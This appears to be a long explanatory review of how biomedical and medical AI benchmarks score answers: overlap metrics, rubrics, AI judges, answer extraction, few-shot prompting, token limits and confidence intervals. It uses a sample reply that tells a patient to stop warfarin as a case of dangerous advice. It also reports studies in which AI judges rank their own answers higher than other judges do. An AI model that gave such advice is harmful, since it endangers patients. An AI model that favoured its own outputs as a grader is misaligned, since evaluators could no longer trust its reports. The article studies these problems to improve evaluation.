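This reply could cause a stroke. The score it gets depends heavily on which of four common methods the testers use.

### Similarity to a reference

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. All 14 words of the reply appear in order in the 22-word reference, so precision is 14/14 = 1, recall is 14/22 = 0.64, and F1 is 0.78.

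A safe reply in different words scores much lower: "No, keep taking it, because stopping could let a clot form. Your dentist should know about the warfarin and will want a recent clotting test." Only five of its 25 words match the reference in the same order ("taking", "your", "dentist", "and", "clotting"), so its F1 is 0.21.

BERTScore allows for synonyms. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. It pairs each word of the reply with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It then pairs each reference word with the most similar word in the reply to get recall, and calculates F1 from the two. Every word of the dangerous reply has a near-identical partner in the reference. If those pairs had a similarity of 0.95, and the eight reference words missing from the reply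 found partners at 0.60, the BERTScore would be 0.88.

Neither method gives "not" any special weight. A reply that copied the reference except for "Do not" would get a ROUGE-L of 0.95. Jiang and colleagues found that embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, often rated sentences with opposite meanings as similar. On a medical test of whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, the embedding model GTE-large was right 23.4% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

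### Checking statements

Another method splits the reference into statements and checks the reply against each one. For long answers in Bio-benchmark, a language model decides whether the reply supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Essential statements get more weight than optional ones. With invented weights of 2 and 1, the warfarin reply comes out like this:

| Reference statement | Weight | The reply |
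|---|---|---|
| Do not stop warfarin | 2 | Contradicts it |
| Tell the dentist | 2 | Supports it |
| Have a clotting test | 1 | Does neither |

Jiang and colleagues define three rates:

- comprehensiveness = weight of supported statements / total weight
- hallucination rate = weight of contradicted statements / total weight
- omission rate = weight of the remaining statements / total weight

Here the three rates are 2/5 = 0.40, 2/5 = 0.40 and 1/5 = 0.20. They always add up to 1 because each statement gets exactly one of the three labels.

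The hallucination rate misses many hallucinations. If the reply also told the patient to take a double dose that evening, none of the three rates would change, because no reference statement mentions the dose.

Jiang and colleagues combine the averages over all answers into one score:

overall = α × comprehensiveness − β × hallucination − γ × omission + δ × consistency

The four weights add up to 1. If the hallucination weight β equals the omission weight γ, the formula subtracts β × (hallucination + omission), which equals β × (1 − comprehensiveness). Telling a patient to stop warfarin then lowers the score no more than leaving the subject out. Testers who want to penalise dangerous advice more heavily have to set β higher than γ.

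Consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the three rates' summed standard deviations to the largest value that sum could take. It measures how little the answers vary, whatever their quality, so a model that contradicted every statement in every answer would have standard deviations of zero and a consistency of 1.

This can rank the worse model higher. Suppose all four weights are 0.25 and the largest possible standard deviation of each rate is 0.5. Model A supports half the statements in every answer and contradicts the other half. Model B supports every statement in 70% of its answers and contradicts every statement in the other 30%. Model A's consistency is 1, so its overall score is 0.125 − 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.25. Model B's consistency is only 0.39, so its score is 0.175 − 0.075 + 0.097 = 0.20, although it supports more of the statements.

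Bio-benchmark's main results report only comprehensiveness for its four sets of long health answers. A score of 70% could mean that the model either left out the other 30% or contradicted it.

### Rubric points

A rubric can cover content that no reference answer mentions, and it can subtract points. Suppose the warfarin rubric gives 8 points for advising the patient to keep taking the drug, 4 for telling the dentist and 3 for the clotting test. The dangerous reply earns 4 of 15 points, or 27%. If the rubric also subtracts 8 points for advising the patient to stop, the reply scores −4/15, or −27%.

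Real rubrics are longer. One LifeSciBench task supplies measurements of gene activity at many spots on a slice of cervical cancer. The model must sort the spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each and recommend one or two targeted treatments. Liu and colleagues print criteria worth 76 points:

- 30 points for the cell types, including 10 for noticing that no group consists of immune cells
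- 15 points for naming five possible drug targets, and 6 for figures on one of them, F3
- 25 points for the recommendation, including two specific drugs and a caveat about immune therapy

The full rubric has more criteria than these. An answer needs 70% of the 76 points, or 53.2, to pass. One that identified all the cell types and named all five targets would score 45 points (59%). Recommending the target NECTIN4 for this patient would raise the score to 50 (66%), which is still a fail. Recommending HER3 as well would raise it to 55 (72%), so the answer would pass without naming a drug, although the question asks for therapies.

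The rubric also counts some insights more than once. A model earns 3 points for naming NECTIN4 as a possible target, 5 for recommending it for this patient and 6 for the matching drug, so 14 of the 76 points depend largely on identifying one protein. LifeSciBench's guidelines for rubric writers warn against this unless the repeated criterion covers a distinct aspect of the answer.

LifeSciBench allows criteria that subtract points, but all those printed for this task are positive, so a model could add a poor recommendation without losing any of the 76 points. For example, it could recommend a drug aimed at F3, which might also hit a lot of healthy tissue because, according to the rubric, F3 is present on 80–90% of the non-tumour spots.

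Even with negative points, an average can hide a harmful answer. If a model scores 90% on each of nine questions and −27% for a harmful answer to the tenth, its average is 78%. A model that scores 75% on all ten and never gives dangerous advice ranks lower. Points earned on a long rubric can also outweigh the penalty within one answer. An answer that earns 55 of 60 points and loses 8 for a dangerous instruction still scores 78%. Reporting how many answers triggered a negative criterion would reveal such cases.

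### A judge's rating

In large suites, a language model usually judges whether a reply meets each criterion. An AI judge can also rate the reply directly, as MedHELM's three judges do. They might give the warfarin reply 1, 2 and 1 out of 5 for accuracy, 3, 3 and 2 for completeness, and 5 each for clarity. The nine ratings average 3.0, a middling score for a dangerous answer, because clarity counts as much as accuracy.

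An AI judge can, however, disregard flaws in a reference answer. Bedi and colleagues found that some reference answers in one benchmark contained facts from the patient's record that the models had not been given. ROUGE-L would penalise every model for omitting them. MedHELM's judges consult the reference only when they need it, and the ranking of the models stayed the same after the team removed the flawed items. But an AI judge had identified those items, so this isn't an independent check.

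MedHELM uses the same criteria for every item in a benchmark. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a non-medical study by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which case-specific rubrics worked better than general ones. Bedi and colleagues suggest such rubrics as a possible improvement.

### Agreement with doctors

To test an AI judge, researchers compare its marks with doctors' marks on the same answers. Raw agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common, so many studies use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 88% of answers, and each marks 70% of all the answers as incorrect. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.71.

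Bedi and colleagues compared MedHELM's jury with clinicians. For *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), doctors chose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, and ten models voted on whether an AI-written discharge summary contained them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, in which ten physicians and nine AI judges marked short answers to German medical questions. *MeditronFO* tests Gemma 4 31B as a grader on 29,511 HealthBench judgements that physicians had also made.

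| Test | The judge decides | Statistic | AI | One doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM | A rating from 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 (jury of three) | 0.43 |
| HealthBench | Whether a reply meets a criterion | Macro-F1 | 0.70 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.67 |
| MedFactEval | Whether a summary contains a key fact | Kappa | 0.81 (jury of ten) | 0.67 |
| MedQADE | Whether a short answer is correct | Kappa | 0.69 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.71 |

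The rows use different statistics and tasks, so only the last two columns within a row can be compared. In every row, the AI judge did about as well as a single doctor or better, but each result has caveats.

MedHELM's evidence that its AI jury agrees with clinicians is the weakest. It comes from 56 answers in two of the suite's 13 free-text benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's agreement with clinicians runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On ACI-Bench, where models turn a conversation into a clinical note, agreement was 0.31 for the jury and 0.45 for ROUGE-L. On MEDIQA, it was 0.63 for the jury, 0.34 for ROUGE-L and 0.67 for BERTScore. The intervals are too wide to show which method is best.

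Agreement is weaker than the 0.47 suggests. The intraclass correlation measures how similarly two sets of ratings separate good answers from bad ones. MedHELM uses the version for the average of two raters, so 0.47 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.3. MedHELM also rescaled each rater's marks to the same average and spread. A jury that gave every answer one point too many would therefore get the same correlation, even though MedHELM reports the jury's scores as absolute values.

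The comparison also favours the jury, because Bedi and colleagues compared it with the average of several clinicians but compared clinicians with one another in pairs. An average is steadier than one person's opinion and therefore easier to agree with. In MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues found a kappa of 0.61 between pairs of physicians, but 0.71 between each physician and the consensus of the rest. This 0.10 difference is larger than the 0.04 gap between MedHELM's jury and its clinicians.

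HealthBench's sample is large, so the interval for Gemma 4 31B's macro-F1 is narrow (0.692 to 0.705). *ClinConsensus* defines macro-F1 as the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". If replies met 80% of the criteria, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with the doctors 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. Yet using Gemma 4 31B as the grader also raised gpt-oss-120b's HealthBench scores. The physicians' judgements cover only criteria on which doctors had reached a consensus, so they don't test the criteria specific to one conversation, on which Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1, the original grader.

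MedFactEval has the strongest agreement, but its scoring task is also the narrowest. It is easier to judge whether a summary mentions an operation planned for next week than whether the summary is good. The jury's lead over a single doctor was also smaller on summaries from a system using DeepSeek-R1, where the jury reached 0.75, about two points higher than the doctor. A summary could contain all three key facts and still leave out something important that the doctors hadn't listed.

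In MedQADE, physicians could decline to judge an answer outside their expertise. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. Its mistakes on hard questions therefore look the same as its reliable verdicts, and testers cannot tell which answers to pass to a specialist.

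### Spotting errors

Agreement over a whole set of answers can hide a judge's weakness on the bad ones. *BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks models to explain how changes in molecules produce a disease or other effect, and uses Qwen3-32B to judge the explanations. To test whether the judge could recognize bad answers, the team made two versions of each reference explanation: a faithful rewrite, and one that read just as smoothly but had the wrong molecules or relationships. The judge gave the faithful versions an average of 4.89 out of 5 and the corrupted ones 2.82. For factual accuracy alone, the averages were 5.00 and 2.21.

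The judge detected the kind of reversal that word overlap misses, but it had the correct explanation to compare with, and the team had inserted the errors on purpose. Subtler mistakes are probably harder to catch.

de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, varied the difficulty. They made about 3,000 pairs of biomedical answers in which a fixed formula determines the better one, and asked judges to choose. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.6 were right on 89% of pairs, averaged over five tasks. In the two tasks where answers could be partly right, they scored 94–95% on the easiest pairs but 72% on the hardest, where a coin toss would score 50%.

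Some of a judge's errors on close calls would hardly matter to a doctor. In one published pair, one answer wins only because it lists a device as "Turbuhaler", exactly as the answer key does, while the other lists it as "Turbuhaler device".

Close calls are common when a suite compares strong models, and the judge's random mistakes make the models look more alike than they are. Suppose model A has the better answer in 60 of 100 close pairs, and the judge is right 70% of the time. The judge will pick model A in about 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 = 54 pairs, so a lead of 20 points looks like a lead of 8.

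Leniency is a more serious problem because adding test items doesn't reduce it. In *CLExEval* (2026), which covers clinical reasoning, even the least lenient judge, GPT-4o mini, passed nearly half of the answers that experts agreed were failures. GPT-4o mini is a small, older model, but a few suites still use judges from its generation.

Running a judge several times doesn't reveal such errors. GPT-5 Chat and Opus 4.6 gave mixed verdicts across three runs on only about 1% of de Oliveira and colleagues' pairs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

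### Judges that grade their own answers

MedHELM used three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and all three were also among the nine models it tested. Bio-benchmark used GPT-4o to grade the professional quality of free-text answers, and GPT-4o was also one of the models it tested. If judges favour their own answers, these results are biased.

The best evidence that AI judges favor their own answers comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team answered 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the study compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

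All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 was about as large as it could be, because the other judges ranked its answers second on average and Opus 5 nearly always ranked them first.

Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear which judge's ranking is closest to theirs. But the judges can't all be ranking their own answers correctly. The figures imply that they give their own answers an average rank of 3.4 out of eight, whereas correct rankings would average 4.5.

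Using a rubric and hiding who wrote each answer did little to reduce the bias. Without a rubric, it was 1.26 places. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. An answer twice as long also ranked about 1.3 places higher, after allowing for which model wrote it. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

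Philipp and colleagues found the same tendency when judges marked answers right or wrong. Four of five judges marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The exception, Qwen3-4B, did so 4 points less often. Five of six judges also favoured another model from their own family, so having a model judged by another from its family doesn't solve the problem.

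The bias may have had little effect on who came first in MedHELM, because the top two models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, weren't on the jury. The middle rankings are less certain. A judge that gave its own answers an extra half point would raise their average by about 0.17 points on the five-point scale, or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.11 separated the best model from the worst on the clinical notes. In Bio-benchmark, GPT-4o is the only judge, so no other grades would offset any bias in its own. In BIOME-Bench, by contrast, Qwen3-32B gave its own explanations the lowest marks of ten models on three of four criteria.

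### Juries and human calibration

A jury helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

The evidence on juries is mixed. In MedFactEval, a jury of ten models agreed with the doctors better than most of the models did alone, and a cheaper jury of three did about as well as a single doctor. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites another study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge. But in MedQADE, the best jury of five had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though Philipp and colleagues had picked that jury for its performance on the same 200 questions.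 The extra votes probably added little new information, because one judge was much better than the others and three of the five jurors were Google models.

Voting also can't remove a preference that all the jurors share, such as one for long answers. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels from different model families, which dilutes self-preference but leaves some of it in the score. Dropping a juror whenever its own family is being marked would mean that models face different panels, some stricter than others. The cleanest solution is a judge from a family with no model being tested, though this is difficult for a suite that tests every major developer's models.

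Whichever AI judges testers use, they also need experts to mark a sample of the answers. For LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues had independent experts score some of the responses with the same rubrics as the automated grader. Testers can use such a sample to check whether a judge is acceptable and to correct its scores. Suppose experts find that a judge passes 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. If the judge passes 80% of a model's answers, the true share of good answers, p, satisfies 0.95p + 0.50 × (1 − p) = 0.80, so p is 67%. If it passes 90% of another model's answers, the true share is 89%. The real gap between the two models is therefore 22 points, although the judge's scores differ by only 10.

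The correction works only if the judge is equally lenient with every model, and a judge that favors its own answers is not. Experts therefore need to mark answers from each model, including enough bad ones. With 100 answers that experts have failed, testers can estimate how often the judge wrongly passes a bad answer, to within about 10 percentage points. They have to repeat this work whenever they change the judge.

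## How much do the prompt and the answer extraction change a score?

A score also depends on steps that have little to do with biology or medicine. Suppose the question is whether the drug imatinib binds the protein ABL1, and the reference answer is 1, meaning yes. Bio-benchmark's prompt asks for reasoning steps and then a final answer of 1 or 0. A model that reaches the right conclusion can still lose the point at five stages:

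1. **Input.** Solved examples can make a prompt longer than the model accepts, so the software cuts part of it off. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, this happened to Llama 2 with five-example prompts for question answering, summarising and simplifying.
2. **Form.** The model writes "strong binding" instead of 1.
3. **Length.** The reply reaches its token limit in the middle of the reasoning.
4. **Extraction.** A program that takes the last 1 or 0 in the reply picks up the 0 in a closing remark about binding "at 10 nM".
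5. **Comparison.** The program finds "1.0" and doesn't recognise it as 1.

Answer extraction can badly distort a score. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that three widely used testing programs put Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems at 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%. The paper's own extraction method gave 80.2%.

### Three ways to find the answer

The oldest method is pattern matching, in which a program searches the reply for a fixed pattern, such as the letter after "The answer is". This is fast and takes little compute, but the rules differ between studies. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) look first for a letter inside a marked box, then for a concluding phrase, and record both the first and the last option letter they find. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) describes a stricter program, which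 returns an error if a reply contains conflicting signals. For example, in the reply "The answer is D. Option B would suit a bacterial infection." the first letter after the phrase is D and the last is B, and a strict program might reject the reply.

Numerical answers can be harder to extract from a model's output than multiple-choice letters. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026) reports that one medical model, Med3DVLM, gave a readable answer to 98.5% of multiple-choice questions but only 70.2% of questions that asked for a volume. Several general models gave readable answers to every question of both types.

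These failures affect some models much more than others, so they can change a ranking. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on general knowledge, reading and mathematics, asking each to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. Llama 3 70B broke this format on more than 60% of the mathematics problems. Qwen3 32B almost always followed it on multiple-choice questions, but pattern matching still lowered its score by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places, because the text after the label didn't match the answer key closely enough. Pattern matching didn't lower Gemma 3 27B's score on the same questions.

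The second method uses a general language model to extract the answer from the reply. This handles unexpected wording better, but it costs more and the model makes its own mistakes. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a benchmark for medical calculations, uses DeepSeek-V3.1 for extraction. When GPT-5.2 repeated the extraction on 20 tasks, the two models agreed on 92.1% of the calculated results and 82.5% of the database fields, and at least one was wrong wherever they disagreed.

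The third method is a small model trained only to extract answers. For xFinder, Yu and colleagues collected about 27,000 training replies and labelled the answer in each, or marked the reply as having no valid answer. The smallest version, with 500 million parameters, extracted 93.4% of answers correctly from replies to tasks that weren't in its training data, against 74.4% for the best set of patterns.

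### BioFinder

xFinder needs a list of possible answers to choose from, so it can't handle a task whose answer is a new protein sequence. Jiang and colleagues therefore adapted it into BioFinder. They labelled 1,428 replies by hand and then retrained the model on sequences it had extracted wrongly. The table shows the share of answers that each method extracted correctly, in percent.

| Kind of answer | Pattern matching | GPT-4o | BioFinder |
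|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 77.5 | 65.8 | 95.5 |
| Short text | 74.8 | 80.5 | 94.3 |
| Number | 68.1 | 67.0 | 95.5 |
| Sequence | 68.0 | 38.5 | 93.5 |
| Average | 72.1 | 62.9 | 94.7 |

The paper reports a gain over existing methods of around 30% in its abstract and over 40% in its introduction. In its table, BioFinder averages 94.7%, pattern matching 72.1% and GPT-4o 62.9%. The 30% fits BioFinder's relative gain over pattern matching (31%), and the 40% may be its relative gain over the average of the other two methods (67.5%). Error rates make the comparison clearer, since pattern matching got 27.9% of answers wrong and BioFinder 5.3%.

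If a model answered 80% of questions correctly and every failed extraction counted as a wrong answer, its score would be about 58% with pattern matching and about 76% with BioFinder. Even with BioFinder, a gap of two or three points between models could come from extraction errors.

GPT-4o scored 65.8% on option letters, which is surprisingly low for such a simple task. It received the same prompt as BioFinder, which had been trained on similar prompts, and might have done better with a prompt written for it.

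BioFinder was trained to extract sequences using replies from the six models that Bio-benchmark tests, so it could be less accurate on a newer model with a different style. Jiang and colleagues report no test on other models, and they don't describe how they kept BioFinder's test replies separate from its training replies. For option letters, the loss of accuracy may be small. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to mark answers right or wrong, and when they left whole families of models out of its training data, its accuracy on those families' multiple-choice replies fell by at most 0.7 points. Finding a long sequence in the middle of an explanation is a different skill and may transfer less well.

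### What five examples teach

Solved examples in the prompt produce the largest score changes in Bio-benchmark. The table gives the six models' average accuracy, in percent, and the answer format specified in the prompts in the paper's appendix.

| Task | Answer requested | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein species | A "function", in free text | 8.8 | 77.8 |
| RNA function | A function, in free text | 4.2 | 82.9 |
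| Traditional Chinese medicine cases | A disease and a syndrome | 31.7 | 65.3 |
| RNA-protein binding | True or false | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| US medical licensing questions | An option letter | 74.0 | 69.0 |

The examples may help by showing the model what form the answer should take. The appendix supports this, since it contains no prompt that asks for a species, and the only protein prompt that fits the task asks the model to predict the sequence's function. Without examples, a model could reasonably describe an enzyme when the answer key names an organism. Examples helped little or not at all on tasks that already specify a simple form, such as true or false. But the appendix has only a placeholder for the question itself, which may have included a list of permitted labels.

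The format can't explain the whole gain, however. A model that had learned only that the answer is a species would still have to guess which one, and would score about 10% on a test with ten equally common species.

A second explanation is that the models copy labels from the examples. Related proteins and RNAs have similar sequences, so if one of the five examples is related to the test sequence, the model only has to find it and repeat its label. Jiang and colleagues don't describe how they chose the examples. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) shows that specialised protein models use a related sequence in the prompt even when half of its positions differ. The scores also look more like the result of copying than of knowledge, because Yi 1.5 34B had the lowest score of the six models on the US licensing questions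 without examples (46%) but the highest on RNA function with five examples (91%). If a few labels dominate the test, the examples could also reveal which answers are common.

The third explanation, that the models worked out the function from the sequence, has the least support. In *Biology-Instructions*, GPT-4o did no better than chance at choosing among 13 classes of RNA when given no examples, and five examples are very few for learning a biological rule.

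Deliberately wrong examples can help separate these explanations. Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, tested this on five tasks, such as predicting whether a peptide, a short protein chain, assembles into larger structures. They used five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The prompts with examples contained 120 to 328 labelled peptides. All prompts listed the permitted labels, so the examples couldn't help by revealing the format.

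With correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the models' average macro-F1 was about 0.63. It fell to 0.41 without examples and to 0.20 when every label was wrong. Wrong labels lowered the score more than removing the examples did in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task. The models were evidently using the labels, because if the examples had taught only the format, wrong labels would have worked as well as correct ones.

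Zhao and colleagues also argue that the models relied on more than the similarity between sequences. This doesn't follow, because a model that copied the label of the most similar example would also fail when that label was wrong. Removing close relatives from the examples would be a better test of copying. The task didn't require a language model, since XGBoost, a conventional statistical program trained on the same peptides, was competitive. The gap between the best and second-best method wasn't statistically significant on any task.

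Examples in the prompt can also teach a model phrasing. In *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* (2025), examples with similar questions raised ROUGE-L more than examples with similar protein sequences in 11 of 15 comparisons. Part of that advantage probably came from shared wording rather than more accurate biology.

Stronger models seem to need examples less. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's average score over 12 datasets rose only from 0.456 without examples to 0.486 with five, and Hou and colleagues found only marginal gains for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Hou and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict this, but it is probably due to a copying error. They report that GPT-4 adapted to the style of the examples on a text simplification task and scored 0.486, while GPT-5 scored 0.221. Chen and colleagues had measured 0.241 for GPT-4 on that task, and 0.486 is the same as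 GPT-4's five-example average over all 12 datasets.

### Scores of exactly zero

With five examples in the prompt, InternLM 2.5 20B fell to exactly zero on two tasks, guide-RNA efficiency and medical reports. Poor predictions rarely produce a score of exactly zero. A model with only a 2% chance of being right on each of the 300 guide RNAs would get them all wrong about once in 400 runs of the test.

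Several failures could produce these zeros. The examples might have led the model to write 0.9 instead of 90%, or to repeat one value that matched none of the guides. Long prompts could explain the zeros on medical reports, since each example contains a whole consultation, but they are a less likely explanation for guide RNAs, which are only a few dozen letters long. The model might also have repeated itself without stopping. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), models had to turn clinical notes into structured records, and such repetition was the usual cause when a program couldn't find any record in the reply.

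BioMol-LLM-Bench reports output validity, but Jiang and colleagues don't, so a reader can't tell whether a model answered badly or the software couldn't read its answers. Reading a few dozen of the raw replies would probably settle the question.

### Why line breaks help with sequences

Most language models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text. Common words therefore end up as one token. Amino-acid letters merge in the same way. The protein fragment MKTAYIAK might become MK, TA, Y and IAK, and because these tokens differ in length, it is hard for the model to keep count of positions.

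Putting each letter on its own line prevents these merges. Jiang and colleagues found that this more than tripled alignment accuracy, presumably the share of letters the model put in the right place. The appendix doesn't show which layout they used for the main results. If they wrote the sequences as continuous strings, the low scores on protein and RNA structure partly reflect the layout.

The disadvantage is a longer input, because every letter and possibly every line break takes up a token. Designers of specialised models face a similar choice. Niktab and Patel (2026) note in *DNATokenizer* that one token per letter preserves every DNA base but makes the input far longer. The review *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Unravel the Mystery of Life* (2025) describes the alternative of cutting sequences into pieces of fixed length. For proteins, there are 8,000 possible pieces of three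 letters and 3.2 million of five, many of which would rarely or never appear in training data.

*Lost in Tokenization* (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by giving a general model background information about a molecule instead of making it interpret the raw sequence. This may be better in practice, but a benchmark that did so would no longer measure whether a model can read sequences. Current models can read them to some extent, as Claude Fable 5.2's results on bare protein sequences show.

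### Reasoning and token limits

Asking a model to reason before it answers can raise or lower its score. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly eight times as many GeneBench-Pro problems at its highest reasoning setting as with reasoning switched off, but the models in DrugPlayGround wrote worse descriptions of drugs when told to reason step by step.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. It scored 47.6% when it answered directly, 41.9% when told to reason step by step, and 35.7% with three solved examples and no reasoning. Reordering the options changed its answer to 59% of the questions. Reasoning turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones. They attribute the loss to long arguments in which the model moved away from the right answer. But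 they also limited replies to 256 tokens and marked unreadable ones wrong, so some of the loss may come from replies that were cut off.

They then skipped extraction. Instead of having the model write a reply, they took whichever of A, B, C and D it rated most probable as the next token. This raised the score from 47.6% to 51.8% on the same questions. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% with this method, which the paper contrasts with 38.2% for written answers. But the lower score comes from PubMedQA, a different test, so the gap doesn't measure how much extraction lowers the score. Yu and colleagues object that reading the first token ignores any reasoning the model would have done.

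*The Coupling Tax* (2026) describes what happens when the reasoning and the answer share one token limit:

accuracy = (share of replies that finish × their accuracy) + (share cut off × their accuracy)

Suppose 60% of a model's replies finish within the output limit, and 90% of those are right, while only 10% of the cut-off replies are right. The model's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. A model that answered directly and got 70% right would score higher, but raising the limit could reverse the order.

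How the limit is enforced also affects the score. OpenMedEval counted cut-off replies as wrong. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical models, describes a method that interrupts the reasoning and tells the model to answer immediately. With a limit of 1,500 reasoning tokens, this method interrupted more than half of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's replies, but on seven medical tasks the model kept 98.2% of the score it got without a limit. MedPsy-4B, which reasons more briefly, kept 96.6% with a limit of 300 tokens. Under OpenMedEval's rule, the Qwen model would probably have lost far more, because its interrupted replies would have contained no final answer.

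## Can scores be compared across models and across suites?

A score depends partly on which items happened to be in the test. Sixty other items of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different result, even with the same model and scoring rule. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true accuracy. For a share p of correct answers on n items, a common approximation is:

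interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 70% of 60 items correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21 / 60) = 0.116, or about 12 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly lie between 58% and 82%. On 1,000 items, the margin is about 3 points. Testers need four times as many items to halve the margin.

The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because chance affects both. Two models scoring near 70% have to differ by about 16 points on 60 items, or about 4 points on 1,000, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

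### Which gaps in Bio-benchmark survive

Eighteen of the 28 main tasks in Bio-benchmark are scored by accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues ran each with and without solved examples, which gives 36 comparisons of six models. The top model led the runner-up by more than the margin of error in only two of them. Both were on guide RNAs, where a model could have scored well by happening on one good value and repeating it.

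Other leads are too small to be meaningful. Jiang and colleagues name Mistral Large 2 as the leader on protein species, with 82% against 79% for Llama 3.1 70B. The difference is six sequences out of 200, and even the lowest of the six scores, 75%, is within the margin of error.

Many of the larger gaps do survive:

- On the 50 US licensing questions without examples, four models scored 84% to 92%, while InternLM 2.5 20B and Yi 1.5 34B scored 52% and 46%.
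- On RNA function with five examples, the top three models (88% to 91%) were ahead of the other three (72% to 79%), though the order within each group is uncertain.
- GPT-4o's drop on the 214 AgentClinic cases when the prompt included examples, from 82% to 62%, is too large to be luck. Its drop on the 86 drug interactions, from 47% to 34%, could be.

These checks are lenient because six models form 15 pairs. Even if all six were equally good, the chance that at least one pair would appear to differ would be well above 5%.

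The interval also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Replies can vary by chance too, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. MedHELM and OpenMedEval used a temperature of 0, Bio-benchmark 0.2, LingLanMedBench 0.6 and BioMol-LLM-Bench 0.7. At the higher settings, a second run on the same items could give a noticeably different score.

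### Paired tests

Testers can detect smaller gaps between models by comparing them item by item. Suppose model A answers 152 of 200 items correctly and model B answers 140. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives the 6-point gap a margin of error of almost 9 points. But if the models answered the same items, only those that one got right and the other got wrong help to distinguish them. Suppose A alone was right on 20 items and B alone on 8. If the models were equally good, each of these 28 items would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Comparing the models this way reduces the margin of error on the gap to about 5 points.

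The totals don't determine the result by themselves. If A alone had been right on 40 items and B alone on 28, the scores would still be 152 and 140, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly a fifth of the time.

In Bio-benchmark, GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt answered 109 of the 120 HeadQA questions correctly, and the next three models each got 100 right. An unpaired test can't distinguish GPT-4o's score from theirs, but a paired test might. A paired test requires each model's answer to each question, and the paper's table gives only totals.

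Bedi and colleagues used paired differences to work out how small a gap each MedHELM benchmark can detect. Their minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a test would find 80% of the time:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between two models. The result ranges from 0.007 for MedDialog, where a model summarizes patient conversations, to 0.092 for RaceBias, where a model must spot racial bias in medical answers. On RaceBias, a true gap of several points could easily go undetected, or a gap of that size could appear by chance.

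### Other questions or other exams

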